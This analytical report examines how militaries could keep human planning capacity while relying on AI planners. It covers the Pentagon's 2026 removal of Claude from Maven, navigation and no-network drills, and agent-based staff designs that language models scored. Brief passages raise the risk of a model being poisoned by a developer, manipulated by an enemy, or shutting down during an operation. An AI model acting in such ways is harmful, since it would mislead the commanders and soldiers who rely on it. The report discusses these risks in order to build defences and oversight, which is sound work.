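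Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. A contractor said the Pentagon's IT staff hated the order because they had only just got operators comfortable using AI. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

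These users still had confidence in Claude, and many thought it better than the alternatives, but their leaders distrusted the company. If Claude had produced a plan that got soldiers killed, its users would probably have been the first to give it up, and nobody would have wanted to keep it for another seven months. We can therefore learn little from the removal about what a staff would do if it suddenly stopped trusting its AI planner. It is better evidence of how hard it is to withdraw a tool that people like.

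### When Claude left Maven

Accounts differ on how long the military used Claude in the war. On 10 September, Michael said that all of the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the start of October, including for operations against Iran. According to 吳's summary of the BBC's report, they meant intelligence analysis in the military's main data systems, which sounds much like Maven.

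Both accounts could be true. The last tenth of the classified work may have been in other intelligence systems that also supported the war, or Palantir may have replaced Maven's main model while some older workflows still used Claude. Neither account is completely reliable, because Michael had a reason to make the change sound quick and painless and the BBC's sources were anonymous. Since the Pentagon was still testing replacements in June, Maven probably did not finish switching from Claude much before the summer.

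This uncertainty would be a serious problem for a staff that distrusted its AI planner because it had produced bad plans. The officers would need to know which of their current estimates and orders had come from the suspect model, so that they could check those first. If an old workflow still sent fuel figures through that model, they might switch off the planner they could see and keep using the model's numbers. A headquarters could trace before a war which model each of its automated tasks depends on, but it might not have time to do so once the war began.

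### Why the replacement was another AI

From the beginning the Pentagon looked for another model. In mid-February, before the break, the official who spoke to Axios said that dropping Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement". After the war began, sources told the Washington Post that the department would keep Claude until it had found a replacement, according to Responsible Statecraft. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by one investment firm moved much faster, and had stopped using Claude for defence work within about a week, but they too were replacing it with another service.

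No public account describes a plan for human staffs to take over Claude's work. One official told Vincent in September that team members had to put every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official sensibly wanted them to learn to use AI, but the rule also gives them less practice at working without it. The rule came just as the department was finding out how disruptive it is to lose a model.

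Replacing one model with another was a reasonable choice. The Pentagon had months of warning, its data was intact, and Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. Going back to human work during the opening days of the war would also have hurt operations. If CSIS is right that Maven multiplied the number of possible strikes by ten, a headquarters without Maven would have been far slower, although removing only Claude might have slowed it much less. Since the Pentagon never needed human planners to take over, the case is not evidence that they would have failed.

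But keeping Claude running meant that for seven months the military fought with the help of a model its leaders had publicly called a security risk. The California court found the government's behaviour inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, noting that the department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after announcing the ban. The appeals court, however, accepted that Hegseth could reasonably worry about a restricted model shutting down during an operation. If the fear was genuine, the Pentagon was relying on a model that it distrusted but could not remove without disrupting the war.

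If its staffs had been able to do the most important work by hand, the Pentagon could have switched Claude off on the first day and accepted fewer strikes until the replacements arrived. It might still have decided to keep Claude, but fallback capacity would have given it a choice. This benefit is easy to miss because it does not depend on the AI ever failing.

During the long phase-out, the Pentagon could have had a few headquarters work for a day without any AI and compared the results with an ordinary day's. Claude would still have been available if they got into difficulty. There is no public sign that the Pentagon did this. The staff who went back to Excel in March in effect ran a small version of this test, but nobody seems to have recorded how well they did.

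### Would several models have been enough?

Michael told reporters in September that, apart from the dispute with Anthropic, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model. Its supplier might have fallen behind competitors, for example, and left the military with a worse tool. He had said in March that he wanted all the leading companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy".

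Michael also said that the change had gone well, and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. These remarks do not show which model is better, because the models had changed in the six months between them and both men may have had reasons to prefer one supplier. The remarks suggest that users who know how one model behaves have to learn how another behaves after a switch.

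Michael is right about the loss of a supplier. A military with several models can survive a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a refusal peculiar to one model, but only if the other models are ready. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". That was true, but the department took until October to finish replacing Claude, because the other vendors' models were not yet connected to the right data and the workflows and agents had been built around Claude.

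A model's connections to other software can matter more than the model itself. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of connections. It could not, for example, work inside the official's inbox. To learn how much protection its second model provides, a headquarters should therefore measure how long it takes to switch. In an exercise, it could announce that the usual model is no longer available and time how long the staff takes to produce a usable plan with the other one.

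Having several models gives much less protection against anything that affects all of them. As an invented example, suppose that on any given day each model has a 5% chance of being unusable for its own reasons, and the enemy has a 2% chance of cutting the link through which the staff reaches all of them. The staff would be without AI on about 6.9% of days with one model and about 2.0% with three. Adding a fourth or a tenth model would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the link. In practice, a capable enemy would choose when to cut the link.

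Data centres can create the same problem. Stanley said in March that engineers were putting the alternative models into "government-controlled environments", according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*. This protects against a supplier that wants to withdraw, but if several models run on the same computers, one missile or power failure can stop them all. Keeping copies in different places, or on computers that travel with the force, would help. The removal of Claude did not test any of this, because the military's networks kept working throughout.

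Extra models are also little help when the data they all use is wrong. Comparing their plans is still worthwhile, since a disagreement may reveal a mistake in only one of them. Agreement is less informative, because the plan could be good or all the models could have the same bad data. An officer who remembers that a flood damaged a bridge last week can catch an error that none of the models has the information to find.

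The reasons for distrusting Claude can also apply to other models. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which helped Anthropic's case but also implies that the replacements are no safer. At a hearing in May, two appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools helped justify the Pentagon's decision, as Bloomberg Government reports in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok are also unpredictable, and Michael's fear that a rogue developer might poison a model applies to other AI companies too.

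The seven months of 2026 showed that the Pentagon can change AI suppliers during a war if the old supplier keeps working until the new ones are ready. The Pentagon would have to remove all the models at once to find out whether its staffs could cope with a cut connection to them or a general loss of confidence in them.

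## Celestial navigation and other drills for working without the machine

The Pentagon replaced Claude without testing how its staffs would manage with no AI at all. Such a test would take a deliberate exercise. The armed forces have some experience of working without other machines they rely on. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars and later resumed, and several headquarters have practised losing their networks. None of these drills took away an AI planner, but the Navy's experience suggests that a fallback can be far less accurate than the machine and still be worth keeping. The headquarters drills suggest that a staff copes quite well until its existing plan runs out.

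### How the Navy lost and restored the skill

In celestial navigation, a navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun, the moon, a planet or a star. The navigator notes the exact time, looks up the body's position in an almanac and calculates the ship's position.

The Naval Academy taught celestial navigation for more than a century. In 1998 it cut the full course and added lessons on computer navigation, according to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015). In the Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course*, Arneson (2015) says that the programme for training officers at civilian universities stopped teaching the subject in 2000 and the Academy dropped it altogether in 2006. The fleet also ended its training in 2006, but resumed it for ship navigators in 2011. The Academy resumed teaching the subject in the summer of 2015.

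The Navy had dropped the subject partly because its computer navigation system was complicated and, as Rear Admiral Michael White, then head of Navy training, said in KPBS's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016), "we don't have infinite training time available." Accounts of why the Navy restored it differ. Military Times credits the growing threat of cyberattacks, which the Academy's instructors also mentioned. But HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that a Navy spokeswoman denied this threat had influenced the Academy's decision. White wanted officers to understand the fundamentals. One instructor's reason was that flooding in the generators had once cut all the power on his ship, and he had not felt comfortable navigating by the stars.

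The Academy's new requirement was only three hours of theory. A student who took the class thought learning to use a sextant properly could take a year. Nearly 600 students also got some practice on summer cruises, but most new officers could not have taken over from a ship's navigator.

The Navy could restart lessons in celestial navigation because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and one of the academy's instructors shared his materials. The Navigation Foundation, a private group, was set up in the early 1980s to stay in touch with people who could teach the subject in an emergency. At its peak it had more than 500 navigators, but it disbanded in 2002 because, its founder said, the old navigators had "all passed away". An army could avoid this problem by having one school or unit continue to plan by hand, so that others can learn there.

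### Crossing the Pacific without GPS

An Academy instructor told Military Times that a skilled navigator can fix a ship's position by the stars to within about 1.5 miles, while another instructor put the error at several miles. GPS is accurate to within feet.

In 2022 the crew of the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship, showed that celestial navigation can be good enough. According to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, they sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego in six days without GPS or electronic charts. The navigator, Lieutenant Commander Caroline Stanton, and her team did the calculations by hand and plotted the results on paper. The ship was never more than about five miles off its track, and on average it was two miles off, which is about ten minutes' sailing at its average speed of roughly 12.5 knots.

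As a safeguard, the captain had sailors in another part of the ship track its position on GPS without telling Stanton's team. They had orders to step in only if the ship strayed ten miles off course. The team therefore had to rely on their own work, but a serious mistake would not have endangered the ship.

Stanton had been teaching her sailors since she joined the ship in April 2021. Earlier in the deployment, they had kept separate plots by the stars from San Diego to Guam and again from Japan to Hawaii. She thought the voyage was possible only because of this practice. The Essex's voyage therefore shows what a well-prepared crew can do with an enthusiastic navigator and a specialist instructor aboard, but it provides little evidence of how an average crew would cope if GPS failed tomorrow.

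### When a less accurate method is worth keeping

Whether a fallback is good enough depends on the job. A two-mile error in a ship's position hardly matters in the middle of the Pacific, but it could wreck the ship near a reef. Similarly, a staff planning by hand might be able to organise a safe withdrawal but not a complicated attack by three brigades, and its commander would need to know this before losing the AI.

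The fallback should also fail for different reasons from the machine. A second GPS receiver is more accurate than a sextant, but it is useless if an enemy jams the satellite signals. Cloud can hide the stars a navigator needs to use a sextant, but jamming doesn't affect it.

This independence is easy to lose. In 2013 the minesweeper USS Guardian ran onto a reef near the Philippines, partly because a digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place. According to the Navy's investigation, the crew had relied entirely on GPS positions and had not heeded the lighthouses. A sextant would not necessarily have saved them, because the reef would still have been in the wrong place on the chart where they plotted their star fix. Similarly, planners who switch to paper maps but copy their fuel figures from the AI's last estimate will carry over any error in that estimate.

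People also tend to keep a fallback in use when the main system often breaks down. David Raymond, a former Army officer, told HeraldNet that his base in Iraq regularly lost power in 2005, and that his unit always kept paper maps on the wall next to the digital ones. GPS had never shut down since it began, so sailors had little reason to practise without it. If an AI planner were very reliable, somebody would have to switch it off on purpose so that human planners could practise.

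### Why planning is harder to preserve

A navigator can learn to use a sextant from a book and practise alone on any clear night. The voyage of the Essex needed a whole bridge team, but Stanton and the visiting instructor could do the essential calculations themselves. Planning depends on more kinds of expertise. *Planning to Fail*, which considers how the Air Force could replace a lost air operations centre, distinguishes the strategist, who turns the commander's objectives into plans, from the combat planners, who assign tasks and weapons to units, coordinate them and write the daily order. Even if each of them is good at the job, the group could still produce a bad plan.

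*Winning with Sustainment* (Fuller, 2025) summarizes what Army trainers in Germany saw in exercises from 2022 to 2024. The headquarters of battalions that supply a brigade often had trouble producing orders. One section works out what supplies the brigade needs, and another turns those needs into missions. When the first section bypassed the second, companies received orders that conflicted with earlier ones. Individual practice would not have fixed this, because the mistake was in how the sections worked together.

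Automation may weaken teamwork too. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated prompts. When the prompts were wrong, these crews made more mistakes and discussed their decisions less than crews with paper checklists. If AI planners have a similar effect, officers could keep their individual skills but lose the habit of telling one another what they know.

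The standard is also harder to set for planning than for navigation, because an adequate plan has to work against an enemy who is changing plans too. A ship's position that was accurate enough in 1950 is accurate enough now, since the ocean doesn't respond to how the ship navigates. Suppose a staff needs twelve hours to plan by hand. If the enemy rearranges its forces once a day, the plan may be useful for several hours. If the enemy starts using AI and rearranges them every six hours, the plan is out of date before the staff finishes it. The officers are as skilled as before, but they no longer have fallback capacity for that kind of fight. They could regain some of it by planning something simpler.

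### Headquarters that practised without their networks

The most detailed public account of such a drill is C4ISRNET's *What happens if the Air Force's command center for all its tankers* (2019), which describes a 24-hour exercise at the 618th Air Operations Center in Illinois. The centre plans and controls the Air Force's transport, refuelling and medical flights around the world, and normally managed about 134 flights a day. At six in the morning on 11 December 2019, its screens went blank. The staff lost both their classified and unclassified networks and were left with little more than landline phones. The centre had never simulated such a large failure.

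The staff worked from printed slides of the daily briefing, which listed missions for the next 24 hours and beyond. They copied the flights onto a whiteboard and phoned airfields to check each departure. A separate team kept its computers so that the drill would not disrupt the most important real missions.

By 1 p.m. there had been no major problems, but the staff expected some soon. Aircrews were about to wake up and find they had no papers giving their take-off times, routes, weather and permission to fly over other countries. The organisers had already found that some other air operations centres lacked staff with the authority to request those permissions, so they could not easily take over the job. The second-in-command of the Air Force's mobility forces thought that taking back control after the outage would be as difficult as handing it over. C4ISRNET's account ends before that stage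 and gives no overall result.

The drill's quiet morning does not show that the staff could plan by hand, because they were mostly carrying out plans they already had. Other units could do this for longer. In Moody Air Force Base's *Moody AFB demonstrates airpower sustainment without communication during Mosaic Tiger 26-1*, a fighter squadron's director of operations says that a published order would let the squadron continue for 72 hours if it lost contact with its operations centre. A 24-hour drill there would hardly test planning. To do so, the drill would have to outlast the orders or begin with an event that made them useless.

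A Missouri Air National Guard group held a longer exercise in May 2025. For four days, its crews worked without the internet, GPS, phones or networked printers, although the internet was out for only hours at a time during the first two days. Crane reports in *Missouri Airmen Go Analog in Cyber Attack Simulation* that planners could not get wind forecasts, so they used printed maps with flight times calculated for still air. The crews measured the wind once they were flying. A 40-mile-an-hour headwind would lengthen a 300-mile flight at 300 miles an hour from an hour to about 69 minutes. The plans were less accurate, but two aircraft still made four successful airdrops.

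Communication on the ground was harder. Task & Purpose's *This National Guard unit went completely analog to simulate a cyber attack* describes airmen running half a mile with details on sticky notes. This slowed everything down, and the officer who planned the exercise worried that a take-off time could change slightly as one person passed it to the next. Pilots also had to navigate with a clock, a paper map and landmarks, a skill they had all learned in training but had not used for a long time. The rest of the base did not take part, so the group did not learn how it would have managed if every office had lost its systems.

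Ground headquarters have had similar difficulties. Fuller found that the supply battalions' staffs often kept vital information only in spreadsheets, on shared drives or on phones, and recommended keeping paper copies in the command post. At a Marine exercise described in the Marine Corps Association's *Supporting the Division in the Next War*, logistics commanders at times lost their chat, tracking system and long-range radio, partly because of enemy jamming and partly because units lacked equipment. In a 2019 exercise, the U.S. Army Reserve had junior soldiers keep maps and logbooks on paper. The sergeant in charge, who had joined in 1987, called such methods "a lost art", and one of his soldiers, aged 21, had never used them.

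Paper maps can have an advantage even when the networks work. The Marine Corps Association's *A New COC* compares two infantry battalions' command posts in the same exercise. One had map boards hung on the sides of three vehicles, with no tents, generators or staff computers, and it survived the whole exercise. The enemy destroyed the other within hours. The account comes from the battalion that survived, and its command post may have lasted because it was small. Still, a headquarters that can work from a map board has more ways to hide.

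None of these accounts gives the time a staff took to produce a plan without its network and compares it with the usual time, so they cannot show how much slower manual planning would be.

These drills also involve staffs that lost ordinary software, which does less of the reasoning than an AI planner would. In July 2026, Army researchers brought COA-GPT, an experimental system for producing courses of action, to a large exercise in California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, the system is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. There seems to be no public account of an exercise in 2025 or 2026 that took such a planner away from a staff using it, though the armed forces may have held one without publishing the results.

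### Reid's competence line

Before designing a drill, commanders have to decide what people should be able to do without AI. Reid proposed a "competence line" for this purpose in September 2026. It divides tasks into those for machines, those shared between humans and machines, and those that soldiers must be able to do alone. Commanders would then train and assess their soldiers accordingly. For the shared tasks, they would decide where AI should speed people up and where human judgement has to guard against its mistakes.

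A planning staff could leave reformatting reports to the machine. Officers and AI could share the work of drafting courses of action and testing them in a wargame. Officers should probably be able to do a mission analysis, estimate fuel and marching times, and write a simple order without AI.

The tasks soldiers share with AI are difficult because soldiers may not learn to do them alone. A commander who puts drafting on the shared list still has to include some unaided drafting in training, or the number of tasks soldiers can do alone will shrink without anyone deciding that it should.

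The Navy taught every Academy student three hours of theory and gave ship navigators proper training. An army could likewise teach all officers enough to help with manual planning and require a smaller group to be able to lead it. This would take less training than bringing everyone to the same level, but the smaller group needs to cover every part of the work, because skill in operations cannot make up for having nobody who understands bridging or fuel.

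Nobody has yet published a test of Reid's proposal. It also leaves commanders much discretion. Officers move every few years, so a division could inherit planners whose previous commanders made different choices. The Army would need a common minimum for planning staffs, with commanders free to add to it.

### What a good reversion drill needs

A reversion drill should come without warning. Officers who know that the AI will be unavailable on Tuesday will spend Monday printing and studying its estimates. This is useful practice, but the drill will not show what they normally know. A headquarters could announce the first drill to teach the procedure, then hold later ones at any time within a given month. A separate team with working systems could protect real operations, as one did at the 618th.

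The drill should switch from AI to human planning in the middle of an operation, so that the staff inherits a half-finished plan, a stream of reports, and requests that the AI may or may not have sent. If the drill starts with a fresh briefing, the staff doesn't have to find out what information the AI had. The drill should also include the return to AI planning, when somebody has to update the system on what changed while it was off.

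A time limit keeps the staff from solving the problem by taking longer. It should come from the operation, such as the hour by which a brigade must leave to reach a river before dawn. The organisers should also set a measurable standard beforehand. The Essex had a clear one, because anyone could see whether the ship was within ten miles of its course. For a plan, judges could check whether there is enough fuel, whether any unit has to be in two places at once, whether the staff requested outside support in time and whether the plan would survive the enemy's most likely response. They should also record how long the staff took.

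Suppose a division has used its AI planner for ten days of an exercise. At two in the afternoon, the organisers switch it off and announce that the enemy has taken the bridge on which the next day's attack depends. The staff has until ten that night to issue a new order. The organisers keep a copy of the AI running in another room, much as the sailors on the Essex watched the GPS, but intervene only if the staff's order would put real soldiers in danger. At ten, they give the order to judges who haven't seen the AI's version. The staff then works without the AI for three more days, so it also has to plan operations for which no earlier order exists.

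Switching the AI off lets staff practise for its failure or denial. To let them practise with an AI they can't trust, the organisers could leave it running but tell them that it has been using false supply figures for two days. The staff would then have to find out which of their orders depended on those figures. Hay also wants soldiers to practise both without AI and with AI that is wrong or that an enemy has manipulated.

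No one knows how often staffs need such drills. The Iowa State experiment on alternating practice was too small to set a military timetable. Hay argues that the Army has to produce its own evidence at its combat training centres, for example by comparing tired and rested units. Those centres already have realistic enemies and experienced observers. If they recorded how long each staff had gone without planning manually and how well it did in the drill, the Army could begin to estimate how quickly the skill fades.

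### Time taken from training with AI

Practicing manual planning takes time away from learning to use AI, which may be the skill that wins the war. The Army faced a similar conflict when it adopted digital command systems. Lindemann, in *When the Screens Go Dark*, quotes a 2002 Army study of the first division to have them. The study found that the division did not have enough people to run both digital and paper systems, and that digital skills faded faster, so units were likely to give digital skills more training time. Officers who can always go back to the old way may also never learn the new one properly. One brigade commander banned paper maps from command posts and later credited the ban with much of the brigade's success in adopting the new systems.

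Lindemann nevertheless wants commanders to be able to switch off the power in a headquarters and trust their staffs to carry on. He also notes that updating paper maps takes time that people could spend watching the screens. Losing that time matters for a division that struggles to fill its fourteen planning posts.

But an occasional drill takes much less time than running two systems all the time. Two three-day drills a year would take six days, or 2.5% of a 240-day working year, plus the organisers' time. The time needed to train people on the machine can also fall. White told KPBS that the Navy's electronic navigation had become easier to use and needed less training, which helped make room for celestial navigation again. AI planners that take instructions in ordinary language may also come to need less training, though officers will still need time to learn where the planners go wrong.

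Drills can also expose hidden dependencies, as the 618th's did with diplomatic clearances. A division might find its own version of the accounting firm's "luxury feature" this way.

The money could instead go towards making the AI harder to cut off. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) reports on the Marine Corps' interest in networks that do not depend on a connection to distant data centres. Such networks would reduce the danger from denial, but they would not help with bad data or a loss of confidence in AI. The Army is also putting renewed emphasis on basic skills in case soldiers lose GPS and radio, according to *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026). Map reading is a good start, but it is only a small part of planning a division's next battle.

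The case for a few demanding drills a year is therefore strong, and much stronger than the case for running a complete paper headquarters every day. Good drills can maintain officers' skill, but when the AI fails, those officers may still not know why it chose the current plan unless they have been planning alongside it.

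## Headquarters that keep people planning alongside AI

Drills take place a few times a year, but a headquarters could also keep its officers in practice every day by leaving part of the planning to them while the AI is running. An American brigade did this in an April 2026 exercise, in which officers worked out the plans and AI tools wrote them up. If the tools had failed, the brigade would have lost little of its ability to plan, although it might soon have fallen behind events. Other proposals, which have much less evidence behind them, give AI agents more of the thinking and keep fewer people. A commander who prefers the AI's plans can still keep officers in practice by having them produce their own, provided they do not end up copying the AI's.

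### A brigade that planned by hand and let AI write the order

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division spent about a year building language models into its staff work. It then took them to the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where units fight a realistic mock enemy. Three captains from the brigade's staff describe in a Modern War Institute article how it produced an order for a complicated defence. Twelve hours into the planning, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood between a whiteboard and a map, and talked through the whole defence, including the ground, the routes, the objectives and what the brigade would do if events went differently. The intelligence and fire support officers interrupted to add details. The talk took twenty minutes, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's standard format.

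The brigade produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours. A headquarters may use a third of the time before an operation, by an Army rule of thumb, and must leave the rest to the units below it. An order that takes 23 hours therefore suits an operation at least 69 hours away. The captains believe most brigades are slower, but they don't report how long their own brigade takes to produce an order without AI.

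AI also sped up the start of the process by listing the tasks and deadlines in the division's order. The captains say the brigade sent its battalions a warning order, which tells them what to prepare for, within an hour. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) quotes the commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, as saying it took less than half an hour. Bell also said that the battalions finished their own orders 72 hours early and that the defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to break through with robots. The extra time to rehearse and lay obstacles probably helped, though one successful defence could have many causes.

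The captains found errors in the drafts that needed correcting: wrong unit names, phase lines (lines on the map that mark a unit's progress) in reverse order, invented names for features of the plan, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. They do not say how many errors there were or how long the corrections took. Officers who had just devised the defence were well placed to spot a reversed phase line, because they knew what the order should contain. If the AI had devised the plan too, they would have had nothing to compare the order with.

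Without the AI, the brigade would have kept most of its planning skill. Its plans officer built the courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer, and at least five people had talked through the defence and knew the reasons for it. The brigade would mainly have lost clerical help. The captains say that each change to a plan means changing the timeline, the task lists and other documents, so officers working by hand would have spent hours keeping these consistent. They could have saved some of that time by issuing a shorter order.

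The brigade's knowledge of the situation was more vulnerable. In ten days its intelligence section received over 25,000 reports from drones and other sources, more than 100 an hour, and AI processed all of them. Without the AI, the section could read only a fraction of them, so officers would still understand their plan but would not know whether the enemy had moved. The AI's list of tasks may be another weakness. Officers checked it, but Pitts's river crossing suggested that a staff learns a good deal by working out for itself what an order implies.

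The exercise tested none of this, because the tools ran on a working connection that nobody attacked. The captains advise other brigades to assume the connection will fail and to rehearse planning without the tools. They also want a named officer to check each type of document.

Bell and the captains give different reasons for keeping AI away from the courses of action. Bell told reporters that language models do not really understand three-dimensional space. The captains argue that the commander should decide where to concentrate the force and which risks to accept, however capable the machine is. Bell's reason will no longer apply if the models improve. A brigade that accepts the captains' reason would keep planning by hand even when an AI could do it better, and its soldiers might have to fight with worse plans.

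### The faults that the Army War College found

An earlier experiment supports Bell's view of the technology. In late May 2025 the US Army War College held a week-long classified war game with staff officers from US Army Northern Command, who used Donovan, Scale AI's language-model system for the military. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan could not be relied on to calculate. When officers asked for a movement time, it produced a plausible guess from its data instead of working out the answer. It also could not reason about geography, and it retained earlier rounds of work only if users managed its memory.

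These faults matter most in a movement table, the schedule of which unit uses which road and when. A convoy covering 180 kilometres at 40 kilometres an hour needs four and a half hours. If the table allows only four, the convoy may still be on the road when the next convoy reaches a crossroads they share. The mistake is easy to miss because four hours sounds reasonable.

Donovan did not improve after the game, because the Pentagon programme that paid for the licences could not pay for further development. But Donovan was a system from the spring of 2025, and Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, acknowledge that the technology has already moved on. A current model that writes and runs its own code can do the arithmetic exactly. Yet almost a year later, the brigade in Louisiana still found travel times that were wrong by up to an hour, so the improvement had not reached every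 tool in use. Software built for the purpose can do much better, as the best tool in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment did.

A headquarters should therefore not count on the AI's weaknesses to keep its people planning. Some officers plan by hand today because the language model plans badly, and they will be under strong pressure to stop once it plans well.

### Three staffs built around AI agents

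In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer describe future headquarters in which AI agents do much of the planning. They propose three replacements for the present staff, whose division into sections goes back to Napoleon, and draw on a different sociologist's ideas for each.

The Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections but makes them smaller and gives each its own agent. An intelligence officer, for example, works with an agent to predict where the enemy will attack. That agent passes the prediction straight to the artillery agent, which picks areas to target and checks the ammunition. Officers review the agents' work in their own fields.

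The Relational Staff is the design with the fewest people. Clusters of agents produce complete, competing plans. A commander might ask one cluster for a defence that channels the enemy into artillery fire and another for an attack before the enemy is ready. Each cluster runs through a whole planning cycle in seconds, and the commander, perhaps with a few other officers, chooses between the plans.

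The Adaptive Staff has more people than that, though fewer than the Networked Staff. If the commander wants to defend a river and a ridge, the officers develop the idea with a planning agent that draws on doctrine and past battles. Other agents then adjust the plan for supplies, the readiness of units and the enemy's likely approach. The officers see the results and revise the plan again, so it is never final.

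The study calls for officers who can take control when the networks fail, but some of the designs would prepare them better than others. Officers in a Networked Staff would know their own fields, but the agents would have done much of the work of fitting the parts of the plan together. The head of a Relational Staff would have judged hundreds of plans without making one, and would have almost nobody to help. Officers in an Adaptive Staff would probably understand the reasons behind their plan best, because they would have revised it repeatedly. They would still be short of people, though, and their agents would have tried and rejected many options that no officer saw.

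### AI models as the judges

Jensen and Strohmeyer considered how each design would cope with three operations from Chinese military doctrine: a sea and air blockade, typically of Taiwan; a campaign of precision strikes on headquarters, supply centres and air defences; and a landing to seize ground for a larger invasion.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude scored the designs. The researchers gave them access to more than 200 texts on staffs, doctrine and the three sociologists. The models first applied the sociologists' ideas to a military staff and listed each design's strengths and weaknesses, then assessed how it would perform. Each design received 90 scores, and the table shows the averages.

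| Chinese operation | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Precision strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Adaptive Staff came first overall because the models predicted that it would keep watching events and revising its plans, and would offer the enemy no single headquarters worth destroying. Its published total of 4.39 seems to be wrong, since its three scores average 4.23, but it would still come first. The Relational Staff won the landing scenario, where the models scored it higher for having people who could coordinate a complicated defence, although Jensen writes in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven’t changed much* (2025) that the Adaptive Staff outperformed the alternatives in each case.

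These scores are very weak evidence about how real headquarters would perform. Nobody set up any of the three staffs, so none of them has planned an operation. The models scored written descriptions that they had helped to develop, and they may have scored one design higher just because its description called it adaptive and full of feedback. The differences are statistically significant, but this means only that the same models would probably favor the same design if asked again, not that they were right.

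Experienced officers took part in the study through three workshops of about ten people each. They discussed the models' output, and their views shaped the study's written assessments, but the scores came from the models. The study calls its results "only illustrative". It also claims that smaller staffs produced workable options faster than today's larger ones, although the models never scored a present-day staff. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the work, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan system the researchers used. Both sponsor and author therefore had an interest in headquarters using more AI, though this doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

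The largest problem for fallback capacity is that the Adaptive Staff's good result against precision strikes assumes, as the study notes, that the network survives and has enough computing power to keep updating the plan. A jammed headquarters would have neither, and the scores don't show whether the design would then do better or worse than the other two.

### Smaller staffs and lost redundancy

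Richards and Arrington argue for smaller staffs on more practical grounds. A small headquarters is easier to split up and hide, and it gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to find. They would cut positions mainly in combining intelligence and keeping running estimates, but they warn that a staff can become so small that losing one person stops it from working.

Their point about hiding is also partly about fallback. Jensen cites the Russian command posts in Ukraine, which became easy targets because they stayed in one place. One missile could kill every planner on a large staff that works at a single site, leaving no one to take over, so thirty planners spread across three sites may be safer than sixty at one.

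But thin staffing quickly becomes dangerous. Suppose a headquarters has one expert in each of seven fields, such as intelligence, artillery and supply, and on any given day each has a 10% chance of being dead, ill or out of contact. The chance that at least one field has nobody is about 52%. With two experts in each field, it falls to about 7%. While the AI is working, it may cover the gap so well that no one worries about it. The gap becomes serious if the AI fails too, and an attack on the headquarters could easily knock out both the AI and the experts at once.

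Cutting staff from the running estimates is also risky, because officers follow events by keeping them. Richards and Arrington might reply that staffs spend too much time polishing information for briefings, and they cite an Army finding that commanders often leave briefings without the knowledge they need. Officers could end up better informed if they spent the time saved on questioning the estimate, but that would require keeping their posts.

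They propose a pilot in which the Pentagon picks one headquarters to test different AI-enabled staff designs. Jensen and Strohmeyer want a larger series of war games, run over several years, that tests competing designs against the same threats, with annual reports to Congress. Either would provide far better evidence than scores from language models. To be useful here, the trial would need to include an ordinary staff for comparison and take the AI away at some point, as in a reversion drill. Otherwise the smallest staff will probably look best, because the trial would measure the savings from a small staff without testing what it lacks.

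### Parallel planning in three strengths

If the AI's plans become clearly better than the staff's, few commanders will follow the brigade in Louisiana and use only plans made by people. Parallel planning lets commanders use the AI's plan while people produce their own for the same problem. (Armies also use the term for a headquarters and the units below it planning at the same time.) The resources it requires vary widely.

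A division gives a rough sense of scale. Harrell counted fourteen authorised posts in its two planning cells and found that the plans cell needs about two days to produce a complete plan. Suppose the division uses an AI planner throughout a thirty-day campaign.

The most demanding form is a full second staff that plans everything the AI plans. This takes another fourteen planners for thirty days, or 420 person-days, not counting specialists borrowed from other sections. It preserves almost everything a fallback needs, including skill, current knowledge, the habit of working together and enough people to take over within the hour. Few armies could staff it, since divisions already struggle to fill the fourteen posts they have. It might make sense for one or two headquarters whose failure would lose a war.

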